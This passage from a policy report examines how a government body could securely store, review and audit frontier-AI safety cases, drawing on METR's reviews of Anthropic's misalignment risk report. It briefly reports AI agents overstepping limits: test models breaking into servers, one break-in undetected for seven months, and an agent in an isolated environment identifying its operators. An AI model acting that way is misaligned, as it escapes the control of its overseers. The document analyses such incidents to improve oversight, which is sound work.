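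The institute has not reported the loss of any developer's confidential files. It says no agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack the institute's systems. But the public account does not discuss developers' files, so it is weaker evidence that none were lost than an explicit finding would have been.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighten control of internet access, monitor tests in real time, and reassess how it designed the tests and their surroundings. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that all three were done, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. UK AISI could then resume most of its testing, although some security work remained.

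The quick containment and frank public report are good signs in a possible host for safety cases. But the incident also shows that a public body with unusual technical expertise can misjudge the systems it runs. A body that both tests models and stores submissions should do the two on separate networks, with separate accounts and administrators. Isolated test environments can reveal more than their operators expect. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in such an environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and part of its research timeline, despite the initial countermeasures.

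A law that sets fixed review deadlines should suspend them if a security failure forces the regulator to stop work for weeks. Otherwise a developer could release Heron without a review because the regulator was repairing its network.

### Keeping and deleting files

The body should keep some parts of a submission longer than others. A deleted file cannot leak from the body's store, but if Heron causes a disaster three years later, investigators will want to know what the reviewers read and why they accepted it. The body could keep the main text, its decision, the reviewers' reasons and the hashes for decades. It might delete the description of a filter bypass six months after the repair, once it has checked that no related model shares the fault. It could delete users' conversations at the end of the review, and return or destroy biological transcripts as soon as the reviewers have finished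 with them.

US agencies can generally destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. If the body promised Heron's developer that it would delete the annex after six months but had no such schedule, it might have to break either the promise or the law. It should get the schedule approved before the first submission arrives. The schedule also needs an exception for open investigations and lawsuits, so that officials cannot use routine deletion to hide a mistake.

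Deletion has to cover every copy. Passages from the annex may survive in backups, reviewers' notes, email attachments and the AI assistant's search index. RAND's level 4 includes copies that expire automatically, which would help with those staff forget. If each annex is encrypted with its own key, the body can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on old backup tapes. It would still have to find any copies printed or saved without encryption.

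Before the body deletes its copy of anything the developer will keep, it should check the developer's copy against the hash. After the deletion, the developer would hold the only readable version and be responsible for producing it on demand.

### Telling developers about a breach

Heron's developer could make better use of an early warning than the chemical plants that CISA kept waiting, because the developer can change a filter or cut off a suspicious account within days. To do that, it needs to know which pages are at risk before the government body finishes its investigation.

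The deadline for notifying a developer should run from when the body has good reason to suspect a breach, without waiting for proof that someone took files. European data-protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator. For an annex that describes unrepaired weaknesses, 24 hours would be more suitable, the same limit that SB 53 sets for developers' most urgent incident reports. The body could keep the first notice brief, listing which files were on the affected system, when the intruder may have had access, and what it does not yet know. The developer would probably then ask whether anyone had opened the annex, and access logs would help the body to answer.

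Officials should agree on a contact and a separate channel in advance, since an intruder might be reading the body's email. They should also tell other developers if the exposed weakness affects their models, without naming Heron unless they have to. Some warnings will be false alarms, and a developer may spend a weekend replacing a filter that nobody had compromised, but that is less harmful than leaving the filter in place while an attacker has the description.

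## How would the body review a safety case?

Once the file on Heron, the hypothetical model, is in secure storage, reviewers have to decide whether to believe it. No government has announced a review of a full safety case for a frontier model. The closest precedents come from British regulators, who have judged safety cases for decades, and METR, a non-profit evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

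### From receipt to written finding

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) usually starts assessing a new reactor design years before construction. Its roughly 700 staff also oversee about 35 nuclear sites. It took five years to assess the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design it cleared in February 2022. Offshore oil and gas operators have needed an accepted safety case since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They must submit the safety case at least six months before a new production platform starts operating.

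A receiving body would have to work much faster, but it could follow much the same steps.

An official would first check that the submission is complete. The file must identify the exact version of Heron, attach every test it cites, list the developer's remaining doubts and name the executive who vouches for it. If the safety case relies on a monitoring trial but omits the results, the official should send it back, and the review period should not start. This check might take a few days, and passing it should imply nothing about the quality of the argument.

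A lead reviewer then gives each claim to a specialist. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main one, and whether the evidence supports each of them. They also suggest repeating some of the developer's tests. The body should write some test questions of its own, because the developer may have tuned Heron's filters on the published ones.

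Suppose the developer shows that its filter stops 99% of dangerous biology requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer replies that it suspends an account after five attempts, which cuts the chance to about 5%. But an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts. The 5% figure holds only if the developer can stop one person from opening many accounts, so the reviewer should ask about that even if the safety case doesn't mention it.

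At least one reviewer should be assigned to argue that Heron is unsafe. An AI tool could help find contradictions, but the body should not treat the developer's own model as an independent critic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment for Claude models.

ONR sorts its questions by seriousness. It uses a "regulatory query" to request clarification or more information, a "regulatory observation" to raise a possible shortfall that needs further work, and a "regulatory issue" to raise one serious enough to prevent approval. ONR publishes its observations and issues, along with the company's plans for resolving them. An AI body could publish how many serious issues remained open, but it might have to keep the text of an issue about Heron's filters secret until they were repaired.

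These exchanges can change the document under review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, it read redacted and unredacted drafts and got more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. The revisions probably improved the report, but a reviewer who helps repair an argument may become less willing to reject it. The body should keep the version it first received and record what changed after each question. METR did something similar in 2026, when it published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report and recommended that people read the original review.

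For each main claim, the finding should state whether the reviewers accepted it, on what evidence and with how much confidence. It should also record any dissent, list what the reviewers asked for but did not get, and set conditions under which acceptance lapses, such as a new way of using Heron. Officials with the power to stop a model would then have reasons to act on, and a later investigator could see where the reviewers had gone wrong.

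### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and his 2009 *Nimrod Review* concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer at the meeting to accept the work. The ministry had put someone too junior in charge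 of the task, without enough supervision. QinetiQ indicated that it was satisfied without properly reading BAE's reports.

The Nimrod safety case went through most of the steps described above, but the developer, the customer and the independent adviser all failed to look hard enough. Buhl and colleagues cite the Nimrod review as part of their evidence that safety cases depend on a capable reviewer, because errors and confirmation bias otherwise go uncorrected. For Heron, the equivalent of "safe anyway" would be the argument that the previous model had similar filters and caused no disaster. A reviewer should accept that as evidence only after checking what has changed, and should never close a review without counting the hazards that remain open.

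### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report is the closest thing to a real trial of this procedure. METR examined the misalignment section, which takes up about 60 of the report's 186 pages and rests on eight numbered claims. Among other things, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that serious unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

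METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public version. They relied on that document alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

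A regulator that could only answer yes or no would have left out most of this. The reviewers accepted the conclusion for a reason that will stop being true as models improve, so approval based on it should expire. If the next model is much more capable, its developer will need better evidence about safeguards, even if the safeguards have not changed.

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic. A body that keeps similar examples secret should at least tell the public whether they made the reviewers more or less worried. Otherwise, a redacted safety case could mislead people even if every published sentence were true.

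In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's work. It agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found that the February report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer who checks only the developer's file could therefore reject a safe model as well as approve a dangerous one.

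### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic has since given a METR team much deeper, "employee-like access", which it announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

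OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR has already used its deeper access to Anthropic to publish an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, which no published safety case would contain. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not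 have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. As a result, the public could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had occurred, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

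Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and publicly. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A public body would want to know about that doubt before the developer wrote its next safety case.

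People who work inside a company can learn things that a document does not show, such as how staff use a model and which forecasts they trust. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the terms of these arrangements and can presumably decline to renew them, so a public body should get its access from a statute. It should also make the final decision on redactions, after hearing the developer's objections. Letting a developer delay publication while it repairs a weakness makes sense, but the delay needs a fixed limit. Otherwise the developer could postpone a critical finding until after it had released the model.

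### How many reviewers?

Effort figures have been published for only a few reviews, so any estimate of the work per case is rough. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 × 11) for one question at one company. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, or 17 person-weeks. Heron's safety case covers three areas: cyber attacks, biology and misalignment. Reviewing each separately at 17 person-weeks would take 51, but reviewers need to study the shared parts, such as account monitoring, only once, so 40 person-weeks per case is a reasonable assumption.

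Suppose that six developers each release four major models a year, and that each reviewer has 40 productive weeks after holidays, training and other duties. The body would then need

6 developers × 4 releases × 40 weeks ÷ 40 = 24 reviewers.

If each developer also sent one small update a month, and each update took three weeks to review, the body would need another five or six people. With lawyers, security staff, records staff and managers, it might employ about 45. At an assumed $300,000 a person for salary, benefits and secure offices, it would cost $13.5 million a year, more than CAISI's $10 million budget.

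The number of releases and the depth of review are both guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them:

| Assumption | Reviewer-weeks per case | Releases per developer a year | Reviewers for new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light review** | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| **Central estimate** | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| **Deep review** | 80 | 4 | 48 |
| **Twice as many releases** | 40 | 8 | 48 |

METR found that progress has roughly doubled, so the last row is worth taking seriously, although a company can improve its models faster without releasing them more often.

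Even if the annual total is right, releases may not be evenly spaced. Suppose Heron's developer releases its four models for the year within two months. In that time, 24 reviewers can supply 160 reviewer-weeks (24 × 40 ÷ 6), and the four cases would use all of them. Nobody would be left to review the other five developers' cases, which normally need about 133 reviewer-weeks in two months. To review everything on time, the body would need 44 reviewers for those two months, and many of them would have little to do afterwards.

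If the four models share the same safeguards, the developer could submit one full case and three shorter ones that explain only the differences. At 12 weeks for each short case, the burst would take 76 weeks instead of 160, and about 31 reviewers could handle all six developers. However, each difference could look harmless even if the fourth model differs greatly from the first. The lead reviewer should therefore compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full review.

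Starting reviews earlier would help more than hiring for the busiest months. Nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts, according to Buhl and colleagues. A case that needs 40 person-weeks of review would take five reviewers eight weeks, plus time spent waiting for answers. If the developer sent its planned argument when training began, the reviewers could do some of that work before the final test results arrived. In busy months, the body could also call on its pool of cleared outside specialists.

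### Objections to safety cases as a regulatory tool

Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case. If the law instead required a particular score on a particular test, outsiders could check whether a developer had complied. Buhl and colleagues concede that subjective review will let some inadequate safety cases pass. They still prefer it for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make a model safe, and rules written today could soon be out of date. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain their decisions, and turn practices into rules as experts come to understand them.

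Guidance can help, but it does not guarantee consistency. The body could measure consistency by occasionally giving the same case to two teams that do not talk to each other. If one team accepted Heron and the other found a serious gap, the body would know that its decisions depended too much on who reviewed the case.

Relying on judgement also leaves room for favouritism. Buhl and colleagues add that regulators may lose expertise if developers always propose the methods, though they note that companies can lobby over fixed rules too. Criticism of METR shows how hard it is to be independent in such a small field. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of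 AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that such ties do not make a review worthless, though METR might have written something different without them. A statute could give a public body the authority and money that METR lacks, but the body would still have to recruit from the same small field.

The most serious objection to safety cases is that they can give false assurance. A bad safety case may be worse than none if officials relax after reading it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. But practitioners are not neutral judges of their own methods, and disasters are too rare for a simple comparison of industries with and without safety cases.

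Some safety engineers think AI researchers have made this problem worse by borrowing the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as only one step. They say AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. They also criticise one published template for citing evidence that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. If AI developers do not adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, the record of safety cases in those industries gives little reason to trust the AI versions.

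Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. They also want officials not to rely heavily on safety cases until the methods and the reviewers improve, perhaps by starting with a provisional body that only gives advice. But if a government waits for mature methods, the models it is most worried about might be released first. The body could begin reviewing at once and state its low confidence openly.

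Researchers also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest asking an outsider to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", hoping that the name would make people look for danger. That history is a reason to avoid the term, but it would still be useful to have an outsider argue against Heron's file.

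The reviewers can also look for signs that the safety case was a formality. They could ask for earlier drafts of the argument and an example of a decision it changed. Heron's developer might show that it delayed an internal launch after a draft exposed a gap in its monitoring. If the argument had never led anyone to alter a filter, postpone a test or restrict a customer, the reviewers would have reason to suspect that the developer wrote it to justify a decision already made.

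### Updates and the 24-hour rule

A safety case can become wrong soon after the body accepts it. Offshore operators must thoroughly review theirs at least every five years and have important changes accepted before making them. Safety cases for frontier models need much more frequent review. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating them at regular intervals and after particular events, such as the discovery of a new way past a model's safeguards. They also want developers to track measurements that support their claims, for example how often a filter blocks dangerous requests after release.

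One proposal would require developers to notify government within 24 hours of discovering an event that weakens a claim in the safety case, even if the event caused no harm. Under California's SB 53, the trigger for reporting is mostly harm. For example, if Anthropic had claimed in a safety case that its test models could not reach the internet, the models' break-ins during tests in 2026 would have contradicted that claim, and the company would have had to notify government within 24 hours of discovering them.

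Suppose a researcher tells Heron's developer at 4 pm on Friday about a method that gets past the biology filter in one in three attempts. By 4 pm on Saturday, the developer would have to name the affected claim, briefly describe the method, list any temporary measures it had taken, and say whether Heron was still available. It would not yet need to know the cause. A fuller analysis might follow within two weeks, then a revised safety case. In the meantime, the reviewers would decide whether Heron's other safeguards were enough, and could alert officials with the power to stop Heron's deployment.

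The reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the event, which may be long after it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in from January 2026 that the company found only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed it. Staff came across the relevant set while assembling material for METR, so preparing for an outside review helped to uncover the incident. Even under a 24-hour rule, the government would have heard only in August, seven months after the break-in. The safety case should therefore explain how the developer would notice each kind of failure, and how quickly, and the reviewers should test that claim like any other.

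Lawmakers would also need to define carefully when an incident counts as discovered. In a wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million. A closer look at those found the same four serious incidents and no others. If every automatic flag had started the reporting deadline, officials would have received millions of useless notices. If the deadline started only when a senior manager confirmed an event, a company could delay reporting by not telling the manager. A better rule would start the deadline when any employee had reasonable grounds to believe the event was real, and would set a separate deadline for checking serious flags.

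The developer and the reviewers should agree on the triggers before the body accepts the case. For Heron, these might include a filter that blocks less than 95% of dangerous requests in a weekly test, an urgent alert that nobody reads for a day, or a vetted customer who turns out to have used a false identity. Minor bypasses that the safety case already allows for could go into a monthly summary. Developers should face a penalty for deliberately late notices, but not for honest false alarms.

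A developer might respond by writing vaguer claims. If Heron's safety case describes its monitoring only as "robust", the developer can argue that almost no single failure weakens that claim, so the duty to notify may never apply. The reviewers should send such a claim back and ask what evidence would disprove it.

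## Who can check a regulator that works in secret?

The secrecy that protects a developer's safety case can also hide a regulator's bad work. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, waits four months for approval while a rival with similar safeguards waits three weeks. Heron's safety case may be weaker, the reviewers may be careless or overworked, or somebody in government may dislike the developer's chief executive. If everything about the review is secret, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

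In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that the government already had a bad relationship with the company, so it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Two months later, the White House finished a framework for testing models before release. The framework could have settled how officials would make such decisions, but the White House kept it secret.

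### The secret testing framework

The executive order behind the framework says the government's tests of cyber capabilities will be classified, but not that the framework itself will be. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official announced the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The official suggested it was unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

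Officials presented the final text to companies at a meeting that week. Nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). People involved said they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models, or exactly which models the framework covered. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to include the rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. If it does, developers could not take away and study the final rules that protect their own secrets.

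Companies outside the meeting knew even less. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

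On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed freedom-of-information requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. It asked for a quick answer because new models come out every few weeks and each release could make the records less useful. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied but did not agree to speed up the request or give a date, according to a sworn statement filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules disable the usual forms of accountability, since "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify". The group said it did not want the classified tests or thresholds.

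By mid-September, the White House science office had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. Marcus learned little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal, dated 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them:

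- the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, on grounds of national security, a cybersecurity statute and internal deliberations;
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as its record on legal authority, on grounds that include legal advice;
- 28 emails and letters naming the "trusted partners" who could use a model early, on grounds of national security, the same statute and commercial confidentiality.

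The government's reasons for secrecy are most convincing for the partners' names. It says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists, and a spy might well target a company that had early access to a model good at hacking. But publishing the names would also show whether officials had favoured their friends. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access by August, and that no one had published the criteria for choosing them. The government could publish those criteria without naming the partners.

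It has a weaker case for withholding the framework itself. It wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but that exemption applies only to classified documents, and an official had suggested in August that this one was unclassified. A senior official may have classified it since, which the rules allow even after someone has requested the document. The cybersecurity statute mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, so a judge may doubt that it covers rules the government wrote. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

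The government could publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy points to export controls, under which officials published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys but kept their own assessment methods classified. A body reviewing Heron could similarly publish which capabilities trigger a review, how long the review may take and who makes the decision, since none of this would help someone attack Heron.

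### What each check can detect

Heron's developer could use published rules to learn what to expect, but not to check whether officials had followed them. Other people would have to check that, and some of them would need to see secret material.

| Check | What it can detect | What the body must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Public version with marked cuts** | Poor reasoning in the visible text; topics the review never covered | Its conclusions, and where it has removed text |
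| **Written reasons** | Unequal treatment; decisions with no safety basis | The full reasons to the developer, an outline to the public |
| **Annual figures** | Delays, backlogs, sudden leniency | Totals, which may identify a developer |
| **Cleared legislators** | Misleading public statements; misuse of powers | Any file they ask for, to a few members and staff |
| **Inspector general** | Political pressure, skipped steps, leaks | Files, emails and access logs, to investigators |
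| **Court sitting in private** | Unlawful decisions; excessive secrecy | The disputed documents, to a judge |
| **Outside audit** | Wrong judgements about safety | Complete safety cases, to technical experts |

Even a heavily cut document can expose serious problems if the cuts are honest. In August 2013, after a records lawsuit, the US government released parts of an opinion by the secret court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. Many passages were missing, but readers could see that the judge had found some of the surveillance unconstitutional and had complained that the government had substantially misdescribed its programmes three times in under three years. The 132 pages about the AI framework also had marked cuts, but almost all of their text was removed. A useful public version of Heron's review would have to leave the conclusions visible and give a reason for each cut.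 US testers may now be publishing less. De Mooy says that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISSI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

Written reasons matter most to the developer, which already knows what is in its own file. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, though it could still withhold the classified evidence. De Mooy wants similar rights for AI developers: a written explanation with narrow redactions, a way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. If Heron's developer received a refusal that cited only "national security", it would not know whether to repair a filter or respond to a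 political objection.

Annual figures reveal patterns that no single decision would show. SB 53 requires annual reports from January 2027. Cal OES must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and California's attorney general must report on warnings from developers' employees. Neither report may identify anyone. They will describe the developers' conduct more than the quality of the state's review, and they may leave out important events. Axios says state laws do not capture what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

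Simple totals can mislead as well. Between 1979 and 2012, the surveillance court rejected only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications, so critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013, its chief judge had staff count more carefully, and they found that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantially during review. An AI body should therefore count both the safety cases it refused and those it accepted only after demanding changes. Because there are few developers, readers could often guess which one it had refused, even without names.

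Legislators with access to secret files can compare what officials say in public with what they do. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was untrue, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Legislators also have to read the files. Before the Senate voted on war with Iraq in 2002, reportedly no more than six senators read the full classified assessment of Iraq's weapons. A committee overseeing safety cases would need technical staff with security clearances and a way to request that secret information be published.

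Committees can also have trouble getting documents. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers about the AI framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Members of the minority party can write letters, but they generally cannot issue a subpoena on their own. In Britain, the prime minister can delay reports by Parliament's intelligence committee. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but it did not come out until July 2020, after a general election.

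An inspector general, an investigator inside a government department, can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general compared four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, with the FBI's files and found 17 significant errors and omissions. The surveillance court had approved all four applications without catching these because its judges saw only what the FBI chose to give them. For Heron, an inspector general could read the reviewers' emails and find out whether a White House adviser had asked them to hurry. That would be especially useful at CAISSI because the White House is reportedly involved in running it.

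However, presidents can remove inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. De Mooy suggests that a reviewing body that fails to publish its required reports should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that its authority should eventually lapse if it keeps failing.

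Judges are harder to remove. In records cases, they decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, as a federal court in Colorado confirms in an opinion published by U.S. Courts. They can also read the disputed document in private. In 2013, a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid and criticised the government for, in effect, governing by "secret law". That ruling would help Protect Democracy if the AI framework turned out to be improperly classified.

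Private hearings work less well when only one side attends, as the Page case shows. British courts partly solve this by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded person but normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with them. Courts also cannot review a decision unless someone challenges it. Heron's developer might challenge a refusal, but it would have no reason to challenge an approval that was too lenient, and nobody else would know enough to do so.

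An outside audit can find lenient approvals. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, invented a company and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. They received one 28 days later, although the company had little more than a mailbox. They then altered the licence and got suppliers to agree to sell them far more material than the original allowed. When they repeated the test several years later with three invented companies, regulators turned down two of them.

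An auditor could test an AI body in a similar way, although it could not pass off an invented company as a frontier developer. With a developer's help, the auditor might insert a serious flaw into a practice safety case, such as a monitoring claim that the evidence contradicts, and see whether reviewers noticed. Each year, it could also ask new experts to review a few of the cases the body had accepted. An audit can show whether officials were right about the model, while the other checks mostly show whether they followed the rules and told the truth. That makes an audit the most valuable check on a body that approves models. It is also the most sensitive, because the auditors would need complete safety cases. They should read these in the body's secure rooms and publish only how many serious flaws the reviewers had missed.

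### Employees who report wrongdoing

Auditors can check only what is in the files. If Heron states in its safety case that staff check every misuse alert, an engineer on the night shift may be the only person willing to tell the government that some go unchecked.

SB 53 protects only those employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The night-shift engineer would probably qualify, but a salesperson who had seen the same problem might not, and a contractor would not. A developer may not punish covered employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's AI rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

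The law also limits who may receive the report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not include Cal OES, which receives the developer's own reports. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency, but only when the employee reasonably suspects a violation of law. An engineer who told Cal OES about a danger that broke no law could therefore be unprotected. A law on safety cases should protect employees and contractors who report to the body that receives those cases.

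The engineer might also want to bring proof. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Telling the body that nobody reads the alerts would be fairly safe if the company had promised in a legally required document that someone would. Copying 10,000 alert records onto a personal drive would be much riskier. In 2016 a federal judge let the insurer Unum keep suing an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because the employee had not yet shown that the law protected him.

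The EU's rules are clearer. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees who meet its conditions can give trade secrets to the authorities. They are not liable for how they obtained the information unless they committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking.

The safest approach is for the engineer to describe the records and let the body demand them from the developer. The body would get a more complete set, and the engineer would not have to carry Heron's secrets out of the building. To avoid exposing its source, the body could ask for several weeks of records from different shifts, or ask every developer for the same kinds of records. If the developer might destroy the evidence first, the body should give the engineer a secure way to hand over a limited sample, and the law should protect the engineer who uses it.

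### The researchers OpenAI fired

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

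The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule against sharing certain information and still enforce it more strictly against people who criticise it. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI did this without knowing what the researchers shared and how the company had treated similar cases. A month later, OpenAI announced an agreement giving METR access within an agreed scope, so it was evidently willing to share sensitive information with METR on terms it had set.

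METR is also a private organisation, so SB 53's whistleblower section does not list it as a protected recipient. The researchers might have had a stronger legal position if they had taken the same information to California's attorney general, provided it concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation. If governments come to rely on private evaluators, the law should protect employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions honestly. Otherwise a developer could invite evaluators in and still control which employees felt safe talking to them.

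### Whistleblowers inside the receiving body

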